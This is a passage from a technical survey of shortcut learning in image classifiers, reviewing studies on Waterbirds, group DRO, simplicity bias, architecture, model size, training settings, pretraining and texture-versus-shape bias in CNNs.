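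The results for birds on grey also suggest that the networks had learned to recognise birds. Even the network trained without counterexamples reached 94% on these pictures. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, may explain much of this result, so Kirichenko and colleagues ran another test without pretraining. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

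When the top half always matched the label, the networks' predictions did not depend on the bottom half, and their worst-group accuracy was zero. With a new last layer, they still reached high accuracy on the digits and the clothes, but not on the vehicles. When the correlation was 99% or 95%, networks with a new last layer did nearly as well on all three as networks trained on the bottom halves alone. So networks can learn a core feature that hardly affects their predictions, but they may fail to learn it when the shortcut is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn.

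### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L_g for the average loss in group g. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with a high loss, and trains on the weighted sum of the losses. The method requires a group label for every training picture. It also requires strong regularisation or early stopping, because a network that has memorised its training pictures has almost no loss in any group, which leaves the algorithm little to improve.

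Group DRO changes the loss function, which is part of the learner. But giving a group ten times the weight has the same effect on the total loss as including each of its pictures ten times, so one could also call the method a change to the data. It belongs with the data repairs for that reason and because it requires knowing which pictures are counterexamples.

It works well on Waterbirds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether it teaches the network to recognise birds better or only to give the bird more weight. They trained networks with each method, then retrained the last layer of each network on balanced pictures.

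| Training method | Worst-group accuracy as trained | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The group DRO network's lead of nearly 22 points disappeared when both networks got a new last layer. If group DRO had produced better features for recognising birds, its network should have kept that lead. The network from standard training must already have had features that distinguished the birds about as well, but its last layer gave them too little weight.

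Izmailov and colleagues found much the same on five other benchmarks, including satellite pictures, chest X-rays and two collections of text. After retraining, no method designed to protect the smaller groups beat standard training by more than one or two points. The satellite pictures and X-rays look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so the relevant features could not simply have carried over from ImageNet. However, all the networks started from pretrained parameters, and their architecture and pretraining strongly affected the quality of the features.

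### Repairs with few counterexamples

Most of these successes depended on having a reasonable number of counterexamples in the training or validation pictures. Delzer and Bender, at the Technical University of Berlin, compared five repairs with far fewer. They used five datasets:

- **Squares:** The label is the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling:** The label is whether a person in a CelebA portrait is smiling, and the shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
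- **Blond:** The label is hair colour in CelebA, and the shortcut is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** The label is whether a tissue sample contains cancer, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles:** The label is the stage of development of an ovarian follicle, and the shortcut is its size.

The first four datasets each had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of each class, leaving two minority groups with 8 training and 2 validation pictures each. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was evenly split in one class and split 98% to 2% in the other, leaving one minority group of the same size. Follicles kept its natural proportions, with 93 training pictures in its smallest group.

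They trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters on each version. On symmetric Squares, the network got every training picture right, including all 16 counterexamples, but its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 1.8%. It had apparently memorised the counterexamples without learning the rule they followed.

Delzer and Bender then applied last-layer retraining, group DRO and three methods that draw on explanations of the network. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut and removes it. RR-ClArC keeps the features but penalises the network for sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates altered copies of each picture that change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the copy to the training set with its original label, which supplies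 the missing counterexamples.

The table gives worst-group accuracies for some of the datasets, using the true group labels where a method needs them.

| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
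| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups, the main measure, in six of the nine tests. But unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher network, which was trained on a balanced version of the data and stood in for a human expert. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD.

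The poor results for last-layer retraining don't contradict those of Kirichenko and colleagues, because the procedure was different. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender used a balanced selection of the original training pictures, just 32 in most cases. They also adjusted the existing last layer instead of fitting a new one. In most cases the network already classified all 32 pictures correctly, so there was little loss left to reduce. For example, an output of 8 for the correct class has a cross-entropy of only 0.0003. On Follicles, where the selection had 372 pictures and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on them, retraining gave the best worst-group accuracy of any method.

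The lack of counterexamples also made the repairs hard to tune. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for most methods by the average of the four group accuracies on the validation set. When a group has only two pictures, each one changes that average by 12.5 points, while a picture in a group of 98 changes it by about a quarter of a point. A network that classifies half of such pictures correctly has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search through many settings will probably find some that look good by luck.

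This happened with P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond. Validation accuracy was highest when the method removed the shortcut after the first layer, but accuracy on the much larger test set was highest when it removed the shortcut after the sixth. The researchers therefore selected a worse network than they could have. With so few counterexamples, a repair may fail because the method does not work, because the training pictures contained too little information, or because the tuning picked the wrong version.

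### What a successful repair implies

When the background matches the bird only half the time, a network that relies on the background does no better than guessing, so training will push it to use something else. This should happen whether the learner has a strong bias toward backgrounds or none at all. Success with balanced data therefore shows that the correlation was necessary for the effect, but not how strongly the learner was biased toward the shortcut.

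Balancing the training pictures can also make the task clearer, which accounts for part of what looks like a correction of the data. If every training waterbird is on water, the labels don't show whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or the scenery. Even a few counterexamples can settle this, and balanced groups make the answer hard to miss.

Changing the learner can also change this reliance. Puli and colleagues reduced it with a loss function that controls how far the network's outputs go beyond what a correct answer needs. Results vary even with standard training. On the usual Waterbirds training set, with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 68.8% for Izmailov and colleagues and 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues. The training pictures and the architecture were the same, so the difference must come from the training settings,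 along with some chance variation.

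## Experiments that change the learner and keep the data

If two cues both predict every label perfectly, a network can fit the labels equally well with either one. When different networks trained on such data keep relying on the same cue, the strength of the correlation cannot explain why. The explanation must involve how easily the networks can extract each cue, which depends on both the learner and what the cues look like.

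### Two cues that predict the label equally well

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated pictures of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour. In one training set, each shape always appeared in its own colour, so either cue was enough to predict the label. In another, each shape always appeared with its own texture. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and a ResNet-50, on each set. After training, they froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers to the outputs of the upper layers to measure how much information about each cue these layers held.

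The layers held much more information about colour than about shape, and more about shape than about texture. In some layers, the cue the network favoured less was harder to recover after training than before, although it predicted every label. Untrained networks with random parameters already showed the same order, so this order must come from the architecture together with the way the researchers drew the cues.

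A layer can hold information that does not affect the network's answers, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about which features the network relies on. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features affect the answers. They made images by joining a handwritten digit and a small picture of a vehicle, one above the other, with a 0 and a car in one class and a 1 and a truck in the other. They trained four convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, and then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had no effect on it.

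One objection is that the vehicles are harder to recognise than the digits. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached only 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone. For that network the digit was a slightly better cue, even though both halves determine the label.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem with artificial data. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number separated the two labels with a single cut-off, but in 10% of examples it carried no information, so a rule based on it could reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers fell into one of seven bands that alternated between the labels. A rule based on any one of them needed six cut-offs but could reach 100%.

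Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, but fell to chance when the researchers randomised the first number. Trained without the first number, the same networks learned the bands and reached 100%. So the networks could learn the better cue from the examples they had, but did not when a simpler one was present. The networks trained with the first number classified at least 98% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised most of the examples in which that number was useless.

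This is strong evidence of a bias in the learner, because relying on the simple cue made the networks less accurate even on ordinary test data. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not remove the bias. Combining several networks, or training them on deliberately perturbed examples, did not make them use the complex cues either.

Later work on the joined pictures is mixed on whether the networks learn anything from the vehicles. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training on a ten-class version did not reduce reliance on the digits. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks do respond to the photographs when one keeps only their highest-ranked components.

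Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared more cues and a wider range of architectures. Their pictures showed simple objects on a black background, and in training an object's colour, shape, size and orientation each determined its label. To see which cue a network used, they tested it on new combinations of these cues. For example, if red squares were class 1 and blue ellipses class 2 in training, a network that put a red ellipse in class 1 was following colour.

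For each cue, they measured how often the network's answer matched that cue over all combinations. With three classes, a network that used only colour would score 100% on colour and 33.3% on each other cue. A fully connected network and a vision transformer both scored close to this. A ResNet-20 also relied mostly on colour but made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. Ten random starting points gave similar results.

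The researchers repeated the test on photographs of faces in which ethnicity, gender and age each determined the label. All three architectures relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but less exclusively than in the earlier test. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' perfect accuracy on pictures like those in training, so the networks probably also used something that nobody had labelled.

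To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues measured the smallest version of a ResNet-20 that could learn each cue on its own. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The ResNet-20 used the cues in the same order. But because the researchers measured simplicity with the same type of network, the result is better evidence about what is simple for a ResNet than about what is simple in general.

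They also changed the network's starting parameters. They trained a ResNet-20 on pictures in which only shape gave the label, so that it had to use shape. Then they moved its parameters by a random amount and trained it again on pictures in which every cue gave the label. After a small move the network went on using shape, but after larger moves it switched to colour. Networks that had started with colour returned to it after much larger moves. The right starting parameters can therefore prevent reliance on colour, but the researchers needed different training data to find them.

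### When the easier cue is less reliable

Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy cue over a more reliable hard one. The inputs were lists of zeros and ones. A weighted sum could extract the easy cue, but the hard cue required an exclusive-or rule, which no weighted sum can compute. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. A small fully connected network relied on the hard cue when the easy cue was only weakly predictive, but it relied mainly on the easy cue when that cue matched the label 80% of the time.

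If the two cues' errors are independent, the odds when the cues conflict are 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 2.25 to one, in favour of the hard cue, so an optimal classifier would always follow it in those cases. Having only 256 training examples may have made the exclusive-or rule hard to learn well, but the network did learn to use it when the easy cue was weak.

In their later work on predictivity and availability, Hermann and colleagues found a way to set the two separately. Their procedure has three steps:

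1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. Draw a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The means set the predictivity. With a mean of 1.28, the sign of the value matches the label 90% of the time, and with a mean of 1.04, 85% of the time.
3. Turn the two values into an input of 100 numbers, x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c, where w_s and w_c are random directions. The ratio α_s/α_c sets the availability of the shortcut.

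Making the shortcut 64 times larger adds no information, since a classifier can cancel the change by making the corresponding weight 64 times smaller. The optimal classifier therefore makes the same predictions whatever the shortcut's scale.

To measure reliance, the researchers tested each model on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With the model's answer ŷ written as +1 or −1, their measure is equivalent to

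reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

If a model always gives the expected answer when the two features agree, its reliance on the shortcut equals the share of cases where they conflict in which it follows the shortcut, minus the share in which it follows the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

Take one of their settings, with a core predictivity of 90%, a shortcut predictivity of 85% and a ratio of 64. The optimal weights on the two values are

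- shortcut: (1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 0.42
- core: (1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04) / (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 1.03

The optimal classifier uses the shortcut somewhat, but this raises its accuracy only from 90% to about 90.7%. On the grid, it follows the shortcut in about 16% of conflicts, so its reliance is about −0.67. Hermann and colleagues show one trained network with a bias of 0.53, which in this setting would mean following the shortcut in about 43% of conflicts.

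They then kept this setting and changed the network. Bias increased as they added layers. In another comparison, they made both features 90% predictive and the shortcut 32 times larger, and trained three networks that differed only in their activation function. The first had a linear activation, so it could compute only weighted sums. The second used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the third used tanh, which flattens large values. The two nonlinear networks had a clearly larger bias, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

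Since the data stayed the same, the nonlinear activation was a cause of the extra bias. These networks were trained with squared error, so a shortcut bias does not require cross-entropy. Cross-entropy could still be a cause, as Puli and colleagues argue, since a learner can apparently acquire a shortcut bias in more than one way.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in pictures of a circle and a square, where the circle's colour carried the shortcut value and the square's colour carried the core value. As they made the circle larger, a ResNet-18 relied on it more. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network had a shortcut bias even if the circle was the less reliable cue. This fits their finding that enlarging the birds in Waterbirds made networks rely more on the birds.

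### Transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches. At each layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets every patch draw on information from every other patch. A convolutional network uses small filters, so it needs several layers to connect distant parts of the picture.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, compared the two types on Waterbirds. They took networks pretrained on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million pictures) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million, according to the paper) and trained them all on Waterbirds in the standard way. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

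| Network | Parameters | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| Convolutional, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, 50 wide layers | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

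The small transformer and the first convolutional network are similar in size. The convolutional network was ahead by about 17 points after the smaller pretraining set, but the transformer was ahead by about 10 after the larger one. Looking at only one column would therefore lead to the wrong general conclusion about which architecture resists shortcuts. The larger pretraining set may not be the only cause of the transformers' gain, because the two versions also used different augmentation during pretraining.

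Worst-group accuracy may exaggerate how much the base transformer and the best convolutional network differ in their reliance on the background. Ghosal and colleagues also pasted each bird onto both a water and a land scene, and measured how often a correct answer stayed the same when the scene changed. With the larger pretraining set, this happened in 93.9% of pairs for the transformer and 92.9% for the convolutional network, a gap of one point, compared with nearly 9 points in worst-group accuracy. However, the 11,788 pairs appear to include the birds from the training set, and a network may recognise those birds in any scene.

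Ghosal and colleagues credit self-attention for the transformers' success. They found that limiting each patch to information from nearby patches made the networks much less robust, which is some evidence that self-attention matters.

Izmailov and colleagues tested a much wider selection of models, including 78 on Waterbirds alone, and saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. Their best counterexample was ConvNeXt Large, a recent convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then on ImageNet-1k. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9%, almost the same as the base transformer's 89.3%, so self-attention is not necessary for a good result. Ghosal and colleagues used convolutional networks with an older design, which may account for much of the gap in their study.

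Smaller changes to a network's architecture can matter too. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) trained networks from random parameters on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured border that usually matched the class, then tested them on photographs without borders. When the border matched the class 95% of the time in training, a ResNet-18 reached 69.8% accuracy on the test. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of pictures, raised this to 78.1%. Group normalisation, which rescales them within each picture, lowered it to 50.5%.

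The differences are large for such a small change, but each figure comes from a single run. The researchers also do not report how well each ResNet-18 would have done if trained without informative borders, so some of the difference may reflect how well the networks recognise objects rather than how much they relied on the border.

### Model size

A larger network can memorise more of its training pictures without finding a rule that covers them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied how this affects training that gives extra weight to rare groups. They weighted each picture by one over its group's share of the training set, so all four groups counted equally.

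One experiment varied the width of a ResNet-10 trained on the hair-colour task in CelebA. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the test pictures in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training picture misclassified more than 60%, even though their average error was lower. A second experiment, on Waterbirds, varied the size of a classifier built on fixed features from a pretrained ResNet-18. A small classifier had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best classifier that fitted every training picture.

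They suggest that large models tend towards whichever solution requires memorising fewer examples. For example, in a simulation with 3,000 examples, the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time, and the inputs contained 100 very noisy measurements of the label and 100 clearer measurements of the shortcut. Even the best combination of the label measurements gives the right label only about 84% of the time, so a model that relied on them would have to memorise about 480 exceptions, compared with about 300 for a model that relied on the shortcut.

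In the simulation, the harm from model size depended on the data. The large models relied on the shortcut, and their worst-group error was about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. But when the shortcut matched the label only half the time, relying on it would have meant memorising about 1,500 examples, and large models did better in the worst group than any of the small ones.

The effect of model size also depended on the training objective, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) limits the finding to reweighted training. With unweighted training, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group accuracy at every size. A small model has to make some mistakes, and extra weight on the rare groups increases the loss for mistakes on them. As with group DRO, the weights have much less effect on a model that can memorise every training picture.

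In the table from Ghosal and colleagues, by contrast, the larger networks of each type did better with standard training after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. After pretraining on ImageNet-1k, size made little consistent difference. Large networks may need enough pretraining to recognise the birds before their extra capacity helps. The number of parameters alone does not predict how much a network will rely on a shortcut.

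### Learning rate, weight decay and augmentation

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) on a range of datasets with known shortcuts. These included Waterbirds, CelebA, coloured digits, and stars and moons whose position usually matched their shape. They found that higher learning rates consistently made networks more robust to the shortcuts. In pictures with two digits, attribution maps also showed that networks trained at high rates relied more on the core digit and less on the brighter digit that served as the shortcut.

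They trace the effect partly to confident mistakes on counterexamples. A calculation with cross-entropy shows why confidence could matter. Suppose colour matches the digit's label in 97.5% of pictures, as in their coloured digits, which gives 39 matching pictures for each counterexample. For simplicity, suppose also that there are two labels and that the network's output follows colour. During training, each picture pushes the output with strength 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the output.

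| Size of the output | Push from 39 matching pictures | Push from one counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.7 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

When the outputs are small, the matching pictures have more combined influence than the counterexample and strengthen the reliance on colour. If they are large, the network already fits the matching pictures well, and the counterexample has almost four times their combined influence. High learning rates may make the outputs this large before the network has memorised the counterexamples. The calculation does not show that the network will then learn the digit's shape, since memorising the counterexamples would also reduce the loss.

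The evidence for weight decay is weaker. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which favours solutions with small parameters. Truong and Truong propose that a network first learns a shortcut that requires large parameters, and that weight decay then slowly pushes the network towards a core feature that requires smaller ones. Too little decay would leave the shortcut in place, and too much would prevent the network from learning anything well.

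The paper's ResNet-18 with batch normalisation fits this pattern, but only weakly. On pictures without borders, its accuracy was 73.9% with weak decay, 78.1% with moderate decay and 74.7% with strong decay. But the small convolutional network did best with weak decay, reaching 58% to 69%, compared with 55% to 58% for moderate decay. The theory also predicts that doubling the decay halves the time until the network abandons the shortcut, but the border experiments did not confirm this. The paper is also inconsistent about the theory's main assumption, because in one passage the shortcut solution has the smaller parameters.

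Weight decay did not help on the two standard collections of photographs either. On Waterbirds, the small network's worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. On CelebA, where the label was smiling and the shortcut was blond hair, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased.

On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, Izmailov and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was about 5 points lower without weight decay than with the best setting. However, after they retrained the last layer on balanced pictures, the network trained without weight decay performed best. Weight decay had apparently made the last layer rely less on the shortcut, without improving the features underneath.

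Augmentation can unintentionally encourage a model to rely on a shortcut. Izmailov and colleagues found that erasing a random block of each training image led to worse features on Waterbirds. They suggest that the block can easily hide the whole bird but seldom hides the whole background, so the background becomes the more reliable cue during training.

### Pretraining

For natural photographs, pretraining seems to matter more than these other parts of the learner. In the table from Ghosal and colleagues, moving from the smaller to the larger pretraining set raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 20 points for the convolutional networks and by 30 to 45 points for the transformers. At a given level of pretraining, the difference between the two types was smaller, and neither was consistently better. The small network that Truong and Truong trained from random parameters did far worse on Waterbirds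 than the pretrained ResNet-50s in other studies, though the architectures also differ.

Izmailov and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the ResNet-50 architecture and changing only its starting parameters. They judged the features by retraining the last layer on a balanced set of images. Networks that started from random parameters were not competitive with pretrained ones on Waterbirds or satellite images, but came closer on CelebA. The pretraining method mattered less. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet was best overall, but three methods that do not use labels, including SimCLR and Barlow Twins, were close behind.

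Pretraining may work mainly because the network learns to recognise the core feature before it is trained on the confounded pictures. To test how much the networks learned from Waterbirds, Izmailov and colleagues skipped the training on Waterbirds and fitted only a new last layer to balanced pictures. An ImageNet ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% this way, compared with 92.9% when its other layers had also been trained on Waterbirds. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it, so training its earlier layers on Waterbirds barely helped.

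Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are also classes in ImageNet-22k, so a network pretrained on that dataset has learned from labelled pictures of these birds whose labels do not depend on the Waterbirds backgrounds. One could attribute the improvement to a better learner or to more data about birds. Pretraining networks on equally large collections with and without birds would help to separate these explanations.

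The learner's effect also depends on how many counterexamples the training set contains. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to learning more from the counterexamples, and found that even transformers made many errors when counterexamples were scarce. In Truong and Truong's experiment, when the border always matched the class, the small network scored 10.2% on photographs without borders, about chance for ten classes. Shah and colleagues likewise found no architecture, optimiser or form of regularisation that made networks use the vehicles when the digits always matched the class.

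## Tests of texture against shape

Convolutional networks supposedly take a shortcut by recognising objects by their texture, meaning a repeating surface pattern such as an elephant's wrinkled skin. People rely mainly on shape, and many researchers had assumed that the networks did too. Since 2018, researchers have attributed the supposed shortcut to the training pictures, the training procedure, the architecture and the test that first measured it.

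Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. An elephant's skin, unlike the water behind a gull, is part of the animal, and in ordinary photographs its texture is good evidence for the label. Texture fails as evidence when it is missing or different, as in a line drawing. Researchers in this dispute mostly treat shape as the core feature because people do.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each category. For manufactured objects, the "texture" was many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. They kept only pictures that all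 four networks classified correctly.

They then combined the two sets by style transfer. This method adjusts a picture until, as measured by a network's features, its layout matches the object photograph and the statistics of its small patterns match those of the texture picture. One of the resulting images showed a cat with elephant skin.

Ten people and the four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into the 16 categories. The instructions to the people mentioned neither shape nor texture. If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

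shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Among networks trained on ImageNet, it was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, had a similar texture bias, so the bias was not specific to ImageNet.

The formula excludes the many answers that match neither cue. In a later measurement, a ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of pictures, the texture in 48.4%, and neither in about 40%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%.

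### Stylised training images

To find the cause of the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the shapes, but the texture no longer indicates the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Since the architecture was the same, they concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

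They also checked that texture was no longer enough to classify the stylised pictures, using a modified ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from patches 9 pixels wide, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. On ImageNet, the right label was among this network's five highest-scoring labels 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On the stylised pictures, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. Evidence from small patches is therefore often enough on ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn more.

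Success on such pictures shows that the architecture can use shape. As with balanced groups in Waterbirds, it does not show how strongly the learner was biased, and the architecture might still favour texture if both cues were equally reliable. Hermann and Lampinen tested equally reliable cues and found indirect evidence that it would favour shape.

### Augmentation, objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied several parts of training separately. They first tested whether shape is harder to learn than texture. They drew large letters made of small copies of another letter, and trained AlexNet and a ResNet-50 to name either the large letter (the shape) or the small one (the texture). Both networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture, and AlexNet needed less data and time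 to learn shape than texture.

They then turned to augmentation. Standard ImageNet training shows the network a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it. A crop that small may contain a cat's fur but not its outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. Replacing random crops with central ones raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Other changes had further effects when the researchers added them one at a time to training with random crops:

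| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + distortions applied more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The training objective mattered less. Features from SimCLR, which learns without labels, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But SimCLR uses strong augmentation, and supervised training with the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so most of SimCLR's apparent advantage came from the augmentation. Some objectives had an effect of their own. Training a network to tell how far a picture had been rotated gave a shape bias of 32.3% with a ResNet-50 and 47.0% with AlexNet.

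Changing the architecture usually had a modest effect on shape bias. With supervised training, AlexNet's shape bias was about 8 points higher than the ResNet-50's in this comparison. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with self-attention over nearby pixels lowered shape bias only from 23.2% to 20.2%, which is evidence against convolution itself being the cause of the low shape bias.

Hermann and colleagues concluded that the statistics of the training data matter most. Augmentation can be described as a change to those statistics, but the photographs were the same throughout. One could equally say that the standard training recipe, which includes random cropping, had been hiding the shapes. The networks had also learned more about shape than their answers suggested. A linear classifier using the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict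 pictures, and the texture in only 65.6%. Much of the texture bias may therefore arise in the last layers, as much of the reliance on backgrounds did in Waterbirds.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three objections to the original test:

- The texture in the pictures also carries colour and pieces of outline. A network that answers "clock" may be responding to the rims of many small clocks.
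- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

Strong evidence supports the objection about the background. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, took one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and changed only the test pictures. Its shape bias was 21.4% on the original pictures, 66.3% when they made the background white, and 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size. They reasoned that texture fills an area while shape lies along edges, so halving an object's width leaves a quarter of the texture but half the outline. The smaller objects were harder to recognise, and the share of pictures in which the network named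 either the shape or the texture fell from 66% to 57%. Tartaglini and colleagues (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background and found that shape bias rose in every model they tested.

Wolff and Wolff also trained a smaller ResNet on simple generated pictures containing colours, shapes and textures. The network tended to follow whichever cue covered more pixels, whatever its type. This fits the earlier evidence on availability and suggests that a bias towards large cues can look like a bias towards texture.

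The background cannot explain the whole difference between people and networks, because people saw the same backgrounds and still answered by shape. The icons may explain part of it. Geirhos and colleagues told another group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias. But they chose from the same icons, so this control does not rule out that the icons contributed to the bias.

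People may also have answered by texture less often because they had trouble recognising the textures. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in two kinds of test picture. On the original cue-conflict pictures, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance.

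Kim and colleagues also criticised the scoring. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The test also limits the answers to a few categories, so if a network's highest-scoring label is "rabbit", which is not on the list, and the next is "cat", the answer counts as "cat". With all labels allowed, networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in an average of 4% of pictures and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% under the restricted scoring.

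Their replacement test shows shapes and textures in separate pictures, using ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 if the right label ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second and so on. Texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. The 0.49 does not prove that the network is unbiased, because the researchers chose categories and pictures in which both cues were easy to recognise. The test also measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, not which one it follows when the two conflict.

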